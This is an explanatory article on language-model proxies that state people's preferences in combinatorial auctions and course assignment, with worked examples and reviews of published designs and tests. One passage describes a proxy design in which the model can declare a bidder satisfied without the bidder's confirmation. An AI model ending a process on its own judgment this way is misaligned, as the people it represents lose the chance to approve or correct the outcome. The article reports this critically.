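# Language-model proxies that state people's preferences in auctions, assignment and voting

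## Why allocation mechanisms need preference reports, and where a proxy fits

A language-model proxy is a program that states a person's preferences for them in an auction, an assignment system or a vote. It uses a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language) to interview the person or read a description they have written. It then converts the result into the values, rankings, bids or votes that the system accepts. Auctions and course-assignment systems rely on people to say exactly what they want, and how much they want it, over a very large number of possible outcomes. Researchers have proposed such proxies since 2023 to relieve people of this task.

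An allocation mechanism is a fixed rule that turns participants' reports into an assignment of goods, places or money, sometimes with payments. Voting rules are similar, with ballots as the reports and a shared decision as the outcome. Both kinds of rule use only the reports, so an honest mistake can do as much damage as a lie.

### An auction with three goods

Suppose a café is closing and its owner is selling an espresso machine, an electric grinder and a hand grinder. Two people want them: Ana, who is opening a café, and Ben, who resells kitchen equipment. A bundle is a set of items that one person receives together, and three items make seven non-empty bundles. A valuation is a function that gives a participant's value for every bundle. Here are both valuations, in dollars.

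| Bundle | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 200 | 230 |
| Electric grinder | 60 | 80 |
| Hand grinder | 40 | 20 |
| Machine and electric grinder | 380 | 310 |
| Machine and hand grinder | 310 | 250 |
| Both grinders | 70 | 100 |
| All three | 390 | 330 |

Ben values a bundle at the sum of its items' separate values, but Ana does not. The machine and the electric grinder are complements for her, because she values the pair at $380 and their separate values total only $260. The two grinders are substitutes, because she needs only one. She values them at $70 together, although their separate values total $100.

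The best division for the group gives Ana the machine and the electric grinder and Ben the hand grinder, for a total value of $400. Efficiency is the total value of an allocation to participants as a share of the highest total possible, so this division scores 100 percent. If the owner had asked only for the values of single goods and given each good to whoever valued it more, Ben would get the machine and the electric grinder and Ana would get the hand grinder. The total would fall to $350, an efficiency of 87.5 percent. Both reports would be truthful, but Ana would have had no way to report that she needs a grinder to go with the machine.

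Participants may also lie about their preferences, which is a separate problem with a partly different solution. In a strategyproof mechanism, no participant can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. Auctions can be made strategyproof with payments named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each participant pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the others receive. Without Ana, Ben would get everything, worth $330 to him. With her, he gets only the hand grinder, worth $20. Ana therefore pays $310 for goods she values at $380, and by the same calculation Ben pays $10. If Ana understated her values, she would not pay less for the bundle she wins, and she might lose it.

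Where no money changes hands, as in course assignment, this device is missing. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) cites a known result that when a mechanism assigns bundles without payments, only dictatorships are both strategyproof and free of waste. Practical systems have a weaker property, "strategyproof in the large", meaning that with enough participants, honest reporting is approximately the best a person can do. Either property removes a motive to lie but does not help Ana work out whether the pair is worth $380 or $340 to her.

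People can also answer queries instead of reporting their whole valuations to a mechanism. In a value query, a person states how much a bundle is worth to them. Ana's answer for the machine and electric grinder is $380. In a demand query, the person sees prices and says which bundle they want. At $220 for the machine, $90 for the electric grinder and $35 for the hand grinder, Ana would choose the machine and electric grinder, which would leave her $70 better off. In a comparison query, the person says only which of two bundles they prefer. Ana would rather have the machine and hand grinder than the two grinders.

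Comparisons are probably the easiest of these to answer, but they don't show how much a bidder values anything. Hudson and Sandholm, in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, point out that an auctioneer who asks only for comparisons cannot weigh one bidder's values against another's, and so cannot in general find the allocation with the highest total value. An auction therefore needs numerical values as well, whereas a course-assignment system can do much more with rankings alone.

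### How fast the reports grow

Three goods make seven bundles, which is a manageable number to report on. Six goods make 63, and each further good doubles the count and adds one. Nisan and Segal (2006) note in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that a full report on 30 goods takes more than a billion numbers. Limiting the size of bundles can still leave too many to report on. A student who picks 5 courses from a list of 25, for example, has 53,130 possible combinations.

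Nisan and Segal proved that asking fewer, better-chosen questions cannot work in general. Any procedure that is certain to find the efficient allocation must also reveal supporting prices, at which every participant likes their own bundle best. When goods interact, one price per good may not be enough, and each person may need a separate price for each bundle. With L goods that is 2^L − 1 prices, as many numbers as one participant's complete valuation contains, so the communication grows exponentially in L.

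A procedure can't skip any bundle and still be sure of finding the best division of the goods. For example, two bidders' values may mirror each other, so that every division gives the same total value. If one bidder's value for any one bundle then rises by a dollar, the division that gives them that bundle becomes the single best, and a procedure that skipped the bundle would miss it.

The result assumes that everybody answers truthfully, so it does not depend on incentives. Tolerating small losses does not remove it either. To guarantee a larger share of the possible value than selling everything as one lot does, a procedure still needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of goods. If the goods are substitutes in a strict technical sense, a price for each good is enough, and a fast procedure can find those prices. But Nisan and Segal show that full efficiency again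 requires very extensive communication for a somewhat broader class of preferences, in which each extra item adds less value the more one already has. Ana's preferences for the machine and grinder fall outside even this broader class.

They conclude that the only hope lies in cases where the designer already knows something about people's preferences. A language model's training text contains plenty about what someone opening a café is likely to need, and a proxy might use that knowledge to skip most of the questions. The theorem would still hold, because the values the proxy fills in are guesses, and a mechanism that relies on guesses gives up the guarantee of full efficiency.

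### What students did with a structured form

Nisan and Segal's bound concerns worst cases and assumes that participants know their own valuations perfectly. How well real people cope with a simplified report has to be tested empirically. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested this with 132 MBA students from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in eight laboratory sessions in late 2011. The school was considering a new way to assign courses but didn't know whether students could report their preferences accurately enough for it to work.

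Each student saw a list of 25 real course sections for the coming term and tried to get a good schedule of five. Nobody can rank the roughly 50,000 possible schedules by hand, so the students filled in a form. They gave each course they wanted a value from 1 to 100, and a blank counted as zero. They could also enter a positive or negative adjustment for any pair of courses, to account for complements and substitutes. The system scored a schedule by adding up its course values and adjustments. Students had ten minutes and a tool that listed the ten schedules that scored highest on their current entries.

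Afterwards, each student looked at up to 19 pairs of schedules and picked the one they preferred in each. Budish and Kessler treated these picks as the student's true preferences and checked whether the form had ranked each pair the same way. A proxy's match rate is the share of a person's own choices that it predicts correctly, and a form's match rate can be measured the same way. The form's match rate was 84.41 percent across 1,661 comparisons, and 92.11 percent across those where the student had marked a strong preference. When the form got a pair wrong, the median gap between the two schedules' scores was about 13 percent, so large errors were uncommon.

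Small errors were widespread all the same, and 75.4 percent of students had at least one. (Soumalias and colleagues describe the result as about 16 percent of students preferring another schedule, but the 15.59 percent in the experiment is a share of comparisons.)

Students also left most of the form empty. On average, they gave values to 12.45 of the 25 courses. They could also adjust the value of any of the 300 pairs of courses, but the average student adjusted 1.08 pairs and the median student adjusted none. Some students may have valued every pair at the sum of its two courses' values, but this is hard to believe of most of them, because a typical list of business courses includes some that overlap.

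Budish and Kessler traced part of the error to the numbers students entered. A contradiction was 21 percentage points more likely when the ranking of two schedules depended on the size of a student's course values than when their order was enough. Another part came from preferences that the form had no field for, such as "some class every day from Monday to Thursday" or "no long gaps between classes". When only the lower-scoring schedule had such a feature, the form was somewhat more likely to rank the two schedules wrongly, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Even preferences that the form could record were sometimes awkward to enter. For example, a student who wants at most one of six similar courses can say so in one English sentence but has to enter 15 separate adjustments on the form.

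The errors reduced the new mechanism's advantage over Wharton's existing auction, in which students bid with points. Each student received one schedule from each mechanism. According to the preferences they had entered in the form, 79 students were better off under the new mechanism and 35 under the old. When students chose directly between the two schedules, 56 preferred the one from the new mechanism and 42 the one from the old. The school adopted the new mechanism, under the name Course Match, because it still came out ahead.

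The 84 percent figure may not hold for forms in general. The students had nothing at stake, little time and an unfamiliar tool. Many of the comparisons were also hard by design, such as the one between the schedule a student received and the schedule a slightly larger budget would have bought. The picks also contain errors. Budish and Kessler repeated the first comparison as the last question, with the sides swapped, and 17 of the 115 students who faced it picked a different schedule the second time. Some of these students may have been indifferent, since the screen had no "about equal" option. Still, if people do not always repeat their own choices, a 100 percent match rate is not a realistic target for any proxy.

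### Proxies before language models

Computer scientists had been working on the burden of reporting well before then, under the name preference elicitation. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) defines this as asking bidders about their preferences so as to best divide a set of goods. A program may find a good allocation long before it has anybody's full valuation. In the café auction, once the owner knows that no available alternative can beat $400, the remaining values do not matter.

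Hudson and Sandholm built a program that works this way on the auctioneer's side. For every bidder and bundle, it stores the lowest and highest values still possible. It assumes that extra goods never make a bundle worth less, so one answer can narrow the range for many other bundles. For example, if all three café goods together are worth $390 to Ana, no smaller bundle of them can be worth more. The program queries bidders only about bundles they might still receive, and it stops when it can prove that no other allocation is better.

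Hudson and Sandholm tested the program on simulated bidders with randomly generated valuations. With two bidders and ten goods, full reports would take 2,046 value queries. The program needed 361 on average, which they report as 17 percent, and the share fell as the number of goods rose. A version that picked questions at random from all bundles asked nearly all of them, so the saving came from choosing which questions to skip. But each bidder still had to answer about 180 questions, each with an exact dollar figure. Because of this difficulty, they also tried queries that accept rough bounds, which a bidder refines only when the program needs more precision.

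*Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) gives each participant a separate learning program, which is closer to a proxy in the sense used here. The method adapts algorithms for learning an unknown function from examples, and it combines value and demand queries. The number of queries grows only polynomially in the number of goods, the number of participants and the length of the valuations when written in some compact notation. A valuation is very short if the person wants only one particular pair of goods, but enormous if they have a separate opinion about every bundle, in which case Nisan and Segal's bound still applies. The method is therefore meant to ask few questions of people with simple wishes, which seems the right aim.

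It is a lot of work for the participants, though. In Lahaie and Parkes's method, a participant must answer a value query with an exact value. A demand query may quote a price for each bundle that differs from the sum of its parts' prices, and the participant must find a bundle they prefer at those prices to the one offered, if there is one. Lahaie and Parkes also set incentives aside and assume honest answers.

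Later work used easier questions. Soumalias and colleagues kept Wharton's form, trained a model of each student's preferences on the entries, and let the student correct the model by answering as many comparison queries as they liked. In simulations calibrated to Budish and Kessler's data, ten comparisons raised the average student's utility by 7 to 11 percent. Real students could gain less, because the simulated ones answer as the simulation dictates.

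In all these designs, people must respond in the mechanism's format, one bundle or one pair at a time. Ana has no way to say that she needs something to grind with, although that one remark would explain most of her column in the table.

### The stages of a language-model proxy

A language-model proxy is meant to use such remarks. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) worry that the classical queries "may still be too cognitively taxing in practice", so they put a language model between the bidder and an auction that otherwise resembles the older designs. Proxies for course assignment and voting differ in detail, but their work divides into much the same stages.

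The proxy first gathers a description, which is whatever the participant says about their preferences in ordinary language. Ana might write that she is opening a small café, needs the machine and some sort of grinder, and has about $400. Descriptions typically go wrong by leaving something out. Ana may forget that a cousin has promised her a hand grinder, or not realise that it matters, and if the proxy chooses its questions badly, the promise may never come up.

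Next it infers preferences. In one of Huang and colleagues' designs, the language model assigns a value to every bundle that the bidder has not priced. The model can make unsupported guesses at this step. It could mistake Ana's budget of "about $400" for the value of the whole lot. Where she has said nothing, it may assume she wants what café owners usually want, and the resulting valuation then only partly reflects her own preferences.

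Then the proxy has to answer a query or compose a bid. It can get this wrong even with a correct valuation. For instance, the language model might miscalculate which bundle leaves Ana best off at the quoted prices, or contradict an answer it gave two rounds earlier. Conventional code can do these calculations reliably once the values are explicit, but nothing checks them when the model answers directly from the description.

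Last, the proxy submits the report. The mechanism's format may be unable to record something the proxy has correctly understood, just as the Wharton form cannot record preferences about gaps between classes. The report may also become binding before Ana has looked at it. The consequences depend heavily on whether the mechanism accepts revised reports. In Huang and colleagues' auction, the auctioneer computes a provisional result, checks through the proxies whether each person is satisfied with their bundle at its price, and requests new bids for those who are not. A system that collects reports once and then publishes the assignment gives no chance to correct them.

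So far the proxy has acted as a translator, submitting its best estimate of the person's valuation. A proxy can also act strategically, submitting the report it expects to serve the person best under the rules, given what others may do. Budish and Kessler told students to report their true values, and compared the new mechanism to someone shopping on their behalf. That advice suits a mechanism in which honest reporting is close to the best strategy, so a participant needs only a translator. Under other rules, a strategic proxy may submit a different report from a translator.

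It is easy to cross the line between them without noticing. The same design by Huang and colleagues multiplies each value the language model inferred by 0.75 before bidding, but leaves the values the person stated unchanged. They do this because overestimates can drive up prices and make the person pay more than a bundle is worth. The precaution makes sense in their auction, which sets prices equal to the reported values.

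The same discount would hurt Ana in the café sale, with a single round of reports and the Vickrey-style payments described earlier. If the proxy infers all of her values correctly but cuts each by a quarter, it reports $285 for the machine and electric grinder, and the rule awards both to Ben. Ana gets the hand grinder for $20. Her gain falls from $70 to $20, and the total value of the allocation falls from $400 to $350.

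## Interviewing bidders in a combinatorial auction

The café sale is a small combinatorial auction, an auction where people can bid on bundles as well as single items. Huang and colleagues built their proxies for this kind of auction. They started with an auction and a questioning procedure that Lahaie and Parkes published in 2004, used a language model for parts of the procedure, and counted how many questions each change saved. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to assigning courses.

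### A bid as a list of bundles

Proxies in this auction submit XOR bids. An XOR bid is a list of bundles with a value for each, and the participant can win at most one entry on the list (XOR is short for "exclusive or"). Huang and colleagues call the listed bundles atomic. The auctioneer works out the value of every other bundle from the list:

v(b) = the highest v(b′) among the listed bundles b′ that b contains

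A bundle that contains no listed bundle is worth zero. Suppose Ana's proxy has listed only three bundles so far: the machine at $200, the electric grinder at $60, and the two together at $380.

| Bundle | Best listed bundle inside it | Value under the bid | Ana's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine | 200 | 200 |
| Electric grinder | Electric grinder | 60 | 60 |
| Hand grinder | None | 0 | 40 |
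| Machine and electric grinder | Machine and electric grinder | 380 | 380 |
| Machine and hand grinder | Machine | 200 | 310 |
| Both grinders | Electric grinder | 60 | 70 |
| All three | Machine and electric grinder | 380 | 390 |

The bid gives the correct values for the three listed bundles and values that are too low for the other four. Under the formula, adding an item never lowers a bundle's value. Economists call this property free disposal, because a person could always throw the extra item away. An XOR bid can represent any valuation with this property if it lists enough bundles.

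Ana's list would have to contain all seven bundles, because each extra item adds something to every bundle she might hold. Ben's would too, even though his preferences are simpler. Lahaie and Parkes point out that XOR bids are short for a person who will be satisfied with any one item, since one entry per item is enough, but as long as possible for someone who, like Ben, just adds up the items' separate values.

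### Prices and objections

The auctioneer collects an XOR bid from every proxy, then solves an integer program, an optimisation over yes-or-no decisions, to choose the winning entries. The program maximises the total reported value, with the constraints that each participant can win at most one entry and no item can go to two people. Solving it took milliseconds at the sizes Huang and colleagues tested.

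Next, the auctioneer sets each participant's price for every bundle to the bundle's value under that participant's latest bid. With the list above, Ana's price for the machine and hand grinder is $200. Each proxy then reports whether its participant is satisfied, meaning that no other bundle would leave a larger difference between value and price. If every participant is satisfied, the result is a competitive equilibrium, and the allocation has the highest possible total value. If not, the proxies of the unsatisfied participants revise their bids and the auctioneer starts another round.

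The auction needs a price for each bundle, although one price per good would be simpler. Blum and colleagues proved that no procedure can elicit XOR bids efficiently if its demand queries quote only one price per good.

When prices are set this way, a bidder's objection gives her proxy information about her values. Suppose Ana provisionally holds the machine and electric grinder at $380. The pair is worth exactly $380 to her, so she gains nothing from the deal. The machine and hand grinder are worth $310 to her and would cost $200. She therefore objects and names that bundle, and her objection shows that her proxy's list undervalues it.

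### Learning the list by removing items

Huang and colleagues' baseline proxy contains no language model. It follows Lahaie and Parkes's learning algorithm and starts with an empty list of bundles, so every price is zero. The participant objects to receiving nothing and names a bundle. The proxy asks what the bundle is worth, then tries removing its items one at a time, putting an item back only if removing it lowers the value. It then adds the remaining bundle to the list.

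A third buyer, Cleo, would pay $300 for the machine with at least one grinder and nothing for any other bundle. She names all three goods, which are worth $300 to her. The proxy keeps the machine because the grinders would be worth nothing to her without it. It drops the electric grinder because the other two goods would still be worth $300, and keeps the hand grinder because the machine alone would be worth nothing. It now lists the machine and hand grinder at $300. The machine and electric grinder together still have a price of zero, so Cleo objects again, and the proxy learns a second entry in the same way. The two entries give the right value for all seven bundles, so she has no more objections.

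Lahaie and Parkes prove that this works for any XOR valuation. If the complete list has t entries and there are m goods, the proxy needs t objections, a final confirmation and at most t × m value queries, not counting the query about the value of each bundle the participant names. For Cleo, the limit is six value queries. For a person who needs all 63 entries in an auction of six goods, it is 378, although a complete report would contain only 63 values. A proxy that stores earlier answers would not repeat questions, but it would still have to ask this person about every bundle, so the procedure saves work only for people with short lists.

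Suppose Ana and Ben each always name the bundle that would gain them most at the current prices. In the first round of objections, both name all three goods, and the auctioneer provisionally gives everything to Ana. That allocation is worth $390, or 97.5 percent of the maximum. Over the next five rounds, the proxies learn the values of less and less valuable bundles, and the total does not improve. Ben's proxy does not learn until the seventh round that he would pay $20 for the hand grinder, and the auctioneer then finds the division worth the maximum of $400.

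The pricing rule causes part of this delay. A participant who gains nothing from their provisional bundle will object as long as the list undervalues any other bundle, including one they will never receive. The baseline therefore keeps asking until every list is complete. Lahaie and Parkes's method also works with lower prices, which leave participants some gain, so they can be satisfied sooner. They conjectured that people would then reveal less, but left the question to later work. Huang and colleagues used the highest prices in all their simulations, so tuning the prices might have made the baseline stronger.

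### Adding a language model

Huang and colleagues propose four designs, each of which keeps a transcript of all communication between the proxy, the participant and the auctioneer.

In the simplest design, the language model only chooses the next step. It receives the transcript, a description of the auction, the current prices and the participant's provisional bundle. It can ask the participant for the value of a bundle it selects, make a demand query, or declare the participant satisfied. The prompt instructs it to be "AGGRESSIVE" about trying new bundles at the start and to try at least three to five before it declares satisfaction, but also to give declaring satisfaction a high priority.

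That last option weakens the auction's guarantee. In the baseline, the questions stop only when the participant confirms that they want nothing else. Here the model can declare this without the participant's confirmation, and if it is wrong, the auction may end with a poor allocation that nobody has approved.

A second design fills in the missing values with the language model's estimates. The proxy works upwards from the smallest bundles and adds an estimate to the list only if it exceeds the value the list already implies. It makes new estimates at scheduled rounds, as the transcript grows.

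As described earlier, the proxy multiplies these estimates by 0.75 to guard against overestimates. A winner pays the full reported value, so with this discount the model can overestimate by up to a third before the winner loses money.

In the café sale, good estimates can let the auction find the best division after two rounds instead of seven. Suppose that after two rounds each proxy has asked only about all three goods and about the machine with the electric grinder, and the model guesses the other values correctly. Ben's value of $20 for the hand grinder becomes a bid of $15. Together with Ana's $380 bid for the other two goods, this makes $395, more than her $390 bid for all three. But if the model had guessed $12 instead of $20, Ben's bid would have been $9, and Ana would have won all three goods.

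The next design adds one open question at the start. The language model writes it, under instructions to elicit dollar amounts and learn as much as possible. In one simulated sale of electronics, the question was which devices the bidder wanted and the most she would bid for them. The answer goes into the transcript, so the proxy can use it in every later estimate.

In all the designs so far, a wrong guess can do lasting harm. The XOR formula takes the highest listed value inside a bundle, so an overestimate for one item carries over to larger bundles that contain it. If the proxy set Ana's value for the electric grinder at $100, it would also value the two grinders together at $100 or more, although the pair is worth only $70 to her.

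The fourth design, a hybrid, deals with this by phasing out the estimates. It asks the open question and uses estimates for ten rounds, then switches to the baseline's item-removal procedure. From then on, it multiplies the estimates by 0.95 each round. An estimate of $100 enters the bid at $75 and falls to about $37 after 14 of these rounds. Eventually only the values the participant stated affect the bid, and the proxy can learn the exact valuation, as the baseline does.

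### Tests on simulated bidders

The tests used simulated bidders, not people. The bidders had to answer questions in words, so Huang and colleagues could not use tables of random values and instead had a language model write a description of each bidder in four steps. The model invented a reason for buying and some tastes, revised them for consistency, attached dollar values to a few bundles, and wrote rules for valuing the rest. The model then used the description to assign a value to every bundle. The simulation answered value and demand queries from these stored values, and it answered open questions with a single sentence based on the description. The proxy had access to the auction and the transcript but not the description.

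Huang and colleagues set up three auctions, each with six items. One sold Apple devices donated to a library, one sold jams and chutneys, and one sold electric scooters and bicycles. They created nine groups of three bidders, 27 in all, and stopped each run after 16 rounds. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, for both the proxies and the simulated people.

The baseline and the design in which the language model only chose the next step both needed about ten interactions per bidder to reach 75 percent efficiency. The design that inferred values needed four, and the one that also asked an open question needed two, which is the basis for the claim of five times fewer queries. The saving therefore came from putting the model's guesses about values into the bids.

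An auction could also keep guesses out of the bids. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) proposes a design for trading in financial portfolios in which a learned model chooses the queries, while the final allocation depends only on what participants have reported and on lower bounds for their values. This is safer for participants, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest it would lose most of the speed.

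The figure of two interactions makes the open question look somewhat less demanding than it is, because one open answer can contain several prices. A simulated jam buyer named the two products she wanted, her limit for a single jar and her limit for the pair in one sentence. The main attraction of ordinary language is that it allows such answers, but this also makes the number of interactions a poor measure of how much thought they demand from a person.

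A target of 75 percent is also not demanding. In the café sale, giving everything to Ben would achieve 82.5 percent of the maximum value, and giving everything to the other buyer would achieve more. The equivalent figure for the simulated auctions depends on their bidders' values. A comparison with a simple rule, such as selling all six items as one lot, would have shown how much of the 75 percent was due to the questions.

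Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid for longer. They first ran it with one bidder at a time to see how quickly it learned a valuation. Its estimates improved faster than the baseline's, but the baseline reached the exact valuation about ten rounds earlier. They say this is because the language model wasted some of its queries and because open questions help more with approximate values than with exact ones. In full auctions, the hybrid's efficiency rose quickly at first and kept rising until the hybrid found the best allocation, as the baseline also did. In an auction that can run to the end, the language model therefore gives a better provisional result but takes slightly longer to finish.

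### Can simulated bidders stand in for people?

The same model set the simulated person's values from a description and estimated them for the proxy, which probably made the proxy's task easier. If the model tended to price bundles in a certain way, such as by rounding to retail prices, that tendency would affect both the values and the estimates.

The tests measure efficiency by the simulated bidders' values, which can be odd. One bidder, Cecilia, is a digital artist who wants an Apple Pencil Pro. She values it at $120 alone and at $720 with an iPad Air. Her description gives no value for the iPad Air with an older pencil, so the model worked one out. It added $600 for the tablet and $80 for the pencil, then took 10 percent off the sum because the pencil was not the Pro version. The result was $612, so the $80 pencil adds only $12 to the value of the tablet. According to the description,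 Cecilia also pays a premium of 20 to 30 percent for items that work together, yet her $720 is just the sum of the two separate values.

Huang and colleagues checked the simulation by giving the same descriptions to Google's gemini-1.5-flash. It produced broadly similar values, so the descriptions work with more than one company's model. Repeated questions about the same bundle also got similar answers. Values rose as the bundle grew, but this is weak evidence of realism because the simulation discards any value that would make a larger bundle worth less than a smaller one. None of these checks compares the simulated answers with a person's.

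In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in seven auction settings and compared the results with human results reconstructed from published experiments. They told each simulated bidder the item's value to it, or gave it a signal of that value, and instructed it to maximise its profit. They then measured how far the bids were from theoretical recommendations.

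The models' errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. People who deviate from this strategy mostly bid too much, but three of the five models mostly bid too little, and only one erred in the same direction as people.

The models did better at showing which kinds of auction are hard. People make larger errors in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, than in second-price ones, and so did the three large models that answered without extended reasoning. An ascending clock, which raises the price until bidders drop out, reduced errors for people and for every model with enough data. But GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, bid almost perfectly where the researchers could measure it, so it made few errors to compare with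 people's. A newer and more capable model could therefore be a worse substitute for a human bidder.

Shah and colleagues recommend using simulated bidders to screen for designs that are easier to use, after checking the models against human results, but advise against using them to estimate how large people's errors will be. By the same reasoning, the ranking of Huang and colleagues' designs is more credible than the fivefold saving. Even the ranking is uncertain, because Shah and colleagues tested how bidders act on values they are given, whereas a proxy must find out what those values are.

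*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck et al., 2026), a study of rental housing, gives reason to worry about that step. It used a language-model interview to produce a first estimate of a person's preferences. When the model set the weights in this estimate directly, the estimate predicted choices between pairs of homes less well than a fixed default. A version that treated the model's output probabilistically did better, with a 25 percent gain in accuracy. Huang and colleagues' proxy instead cuts every guess by a quarter, however strong or weak the model's grounds for it.

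Only an experiment with human bidders can show how well the interview works. Huang and colleagues list such an experiment as future work, along with larger auctions and more advanced models.

### Larger auctions, stronger rivals and honest answers

Larger auctions are a problem because the designs that infer values call the language model once for every unpriced bundle. With six items, that is at most 63 calls per participant each time the proxy updates its guesses. With 20 items, it could be more than a million. In a bachelor's thesis, *LLM-based Proxies for Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions*, Huang (2024) limits the guesses to smaller bundles, so that their number grows only polynomially with the number of items, and reports that efficiency stays high. With a limit of three items per bundle, an auction of 20 items would need 1,350 guesses. However, the proxy can then no longer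 guess the extra value of a larger set. If a person wants four items only as a complete set, the bid would show no value for that set until the proxy happened to ask about it.

The proxies' measured advantage also depends on the baseline. Lahaie and Parkes designed their procedure to stop as soon as it finds the best allocation, which can happen before it has collected every valuation. At the prices Huang and colleagues chose, the procedure loses most of that benefit, and their main comparison cut it off after 16 rounds. Newer auctions use machine learning to predict values from structured answers and stop well before collecting every valuation. The University of Zurich's *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* page describes one, MLHCA, that reduces the number of queries and substantially cuts the loss of value in experiments. Huang and colleagues mention earlier methods of this type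 but did not compare their proxies with them. Much of the proxies' advantage may come simply from guessing valuations, which these methods also do without a language model.

All of the tests assume that participants answer honestly, but the auction gives them a reason not to. An appendix to the revised paper calls the outcome "incentive-compatible", meaning that honesty is in each participant's interest. This is hard to reconcile with prices equal to reported values. If Ana and Ben answer truthfully, Ana pays $380 for goods worth $380 to her and gains nothing. If she instead lowers each of her reported values by $60, but not below zero, she still wins the machine and electric grinder and pays $320.

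## Answering a student's comparison queries from one written description

Huang and colleagues' auction gives bidders an incentive to understate their values. Universities don't charge for course places, and Course Match, the system Wharton adopted to assign them, removes most of that incentive by using fake money. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* adds a proxy to a later version of Course Match. The student writes one description of what she wants, and the proxy uses it to answer about 300 comparison queries, far more than most students would be willing to answer themselves.

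### Shopping with fake money

*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that allocates seats in up to 350 courses a semester to about 1,700 students at Wharton. Students first report their preferences, and the system gives each of them a budget of fake money, with small random differences between budgets. A computer then searches for course prices at which the number of students in each course roughly matches the number of seats when every student gets the best schedule she can afford. Each student receives that schedule. Economists call the result an approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or A-CEEI.

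The budgets differ to help the search succeed. If two students with the same preferences and the same budget both wanted the last seat in a course, then at any given price, either both or neither could afford it.

In theory, no other assignment would make one student better off without making another worse off. A student may still envy someone else's schedule, but taking a single course out of that schedule would be enough to end the envy. And in a large school one student's report hardly moves the prices, which makes the system strategyproof in the large. (Soumalias and colleagues note that later research found a possible way to manipulate the original system, and they include an extra constraint against it in their own version.)

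The prices balance supply and demand only approximately. With 300 courses and up to eight courses per student, the theoretical limit on the errors would allow every course to be two seats over or under its capacity. Courses can't exceed their capacity, so Course Match next raises the prices of overfull courses until the students fit. It then increases all budgets by a fixed percentage and lets students, one at a time, buy the remaining seats.

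Budish and colleagues warn that if students misstate their preferences, the system solves the wrong problem. Wharton's form asks for course values and pairwise adjustments, and Budish and Kessler's students left much of it blank. Columbia Business School and the University of Toronto ask for less. According to Soumalias and colleagues, students there sort courses into four priority groups and rank them within each group. The only combinations they can report are pairs they do not want together.

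### Correcting the form with comparison queries

Soumalias and colleagues let students correct their forms by choosing between two schedules at a time. Their worked example has four courses. Suppose these are Finance, Marketing, Negotiation and Statistics, and a student can take two of them with a budget of 1. Finance and Marketing cost 0.6 each and the other two cost 0.3 each, so she can afford any pair except Finance with Marketing. Each value she enters in the form is slightly wrong.

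| | Finance | Marketing | Negotiation | Statistics | Best affordable pair | True value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | Finance and Negotiation | 135 |
| Form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | Marketing and Statistics | 110 |
| After one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | Finance and Statistics | 125 |
| After two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | Finance and Negotiation | 135 |

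Based on the form, the system would give her Marketing and Statistics. It asks her to compare that pair with Finance and Statistics, which has the second-highest score. She prefers Finance and Statistics, so the system raises its value for Finance and lowers the one for Marketing. Next it asks about Finance and Negotiation, and uses her answer to correct the order of the two cheaper courses. After two answers the system has found her best schedule, although three of its four values are still wrong.

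With 25 courses there are far more schedules to search, so the system tries to learn as much as possible from each answer. It keeps a ranked list of the schedules the student has already compared. It picks the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value that is not yet on the list and asks her to compare it with one in the middle. Her answer rules out half the list, and the system repeats the process in the remaining half until it finds the new schedule's place. Twenty-five answers are enough to rank at least ten schedules, which gives her preference in all 45 pairs among them.

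Soumalias and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 students, 25 courses and a quarter more seats than the students needed. With the form alone, the average student got 79.3 percent of the value she would have got if the system had known everyone's full preferences. Twenty answers per student raised this to 90.2 percent. On the same scale, the worst-off student's value rose from 41.5 to 55.1 percent.

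When the simulated students filled in the form without mistakes, the average was 98.8 percent. The form could therefore record nearly everything these students cared about, and almost all of the loss came from errors and omissions.

The choice of questions made a large difference. Twenty comparisons between random schedules raised the average by only 1.6 percentage points. After five such questions, the system could already predict more than 90 percent of the answers correctly, so it learned little from asking more. It correctly predicted only about 50 to 60 percent of the answers to questions it selected by the ranking method.

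### One description, 300 answers

Making twenty comparisons between five-course schedules is still a fair amount of work. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, a proxy answers the comparisons for the student. She still fills in the form and also writes a description of what she wants. She might say that she wants her classes close together so that she has a day off, or that two courses cover similar topics but she needs one of them to graduate.

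The system first trains ten neural networks on the form, each from a different random starting point, to predict the student's value for any schedule. Their predictions tend to be similar for schedules that the data cover well and to differ for the rest, so the spread of the predictions measures the system's uncertainty.

The system chooses each query by double Thompson sampling. It picks one of the ten networks at random and finds the schedule that this network values most. It repeats this until it finds a different schedule, then asks which of the two the student would prefer. Both are serious candidates for her best schedule, so the answer is likely to affect what she receives.

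The proxy reads the description and the two schedules, then fills in a template. For each schedule, it lists the courses and how much the student likes them, followed by any complements and substitutes among them. It then weighs these points in a few sentences and chooses a schedule. The researchers added the template because direct questions often produced wrong answers, especially when the description was long and mentioned many courses.

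The proxy can still weigh schedules crudely. In one example, it rated schedule B higher on the attractiveness of its courses but schedule A higher on complements and on substitutes. It wrongly chose A because A led on two of the three points, regardless of the size of each lead. In another example, it described the same two courses as both strong complements and substitutes, but still picked the right schedule.

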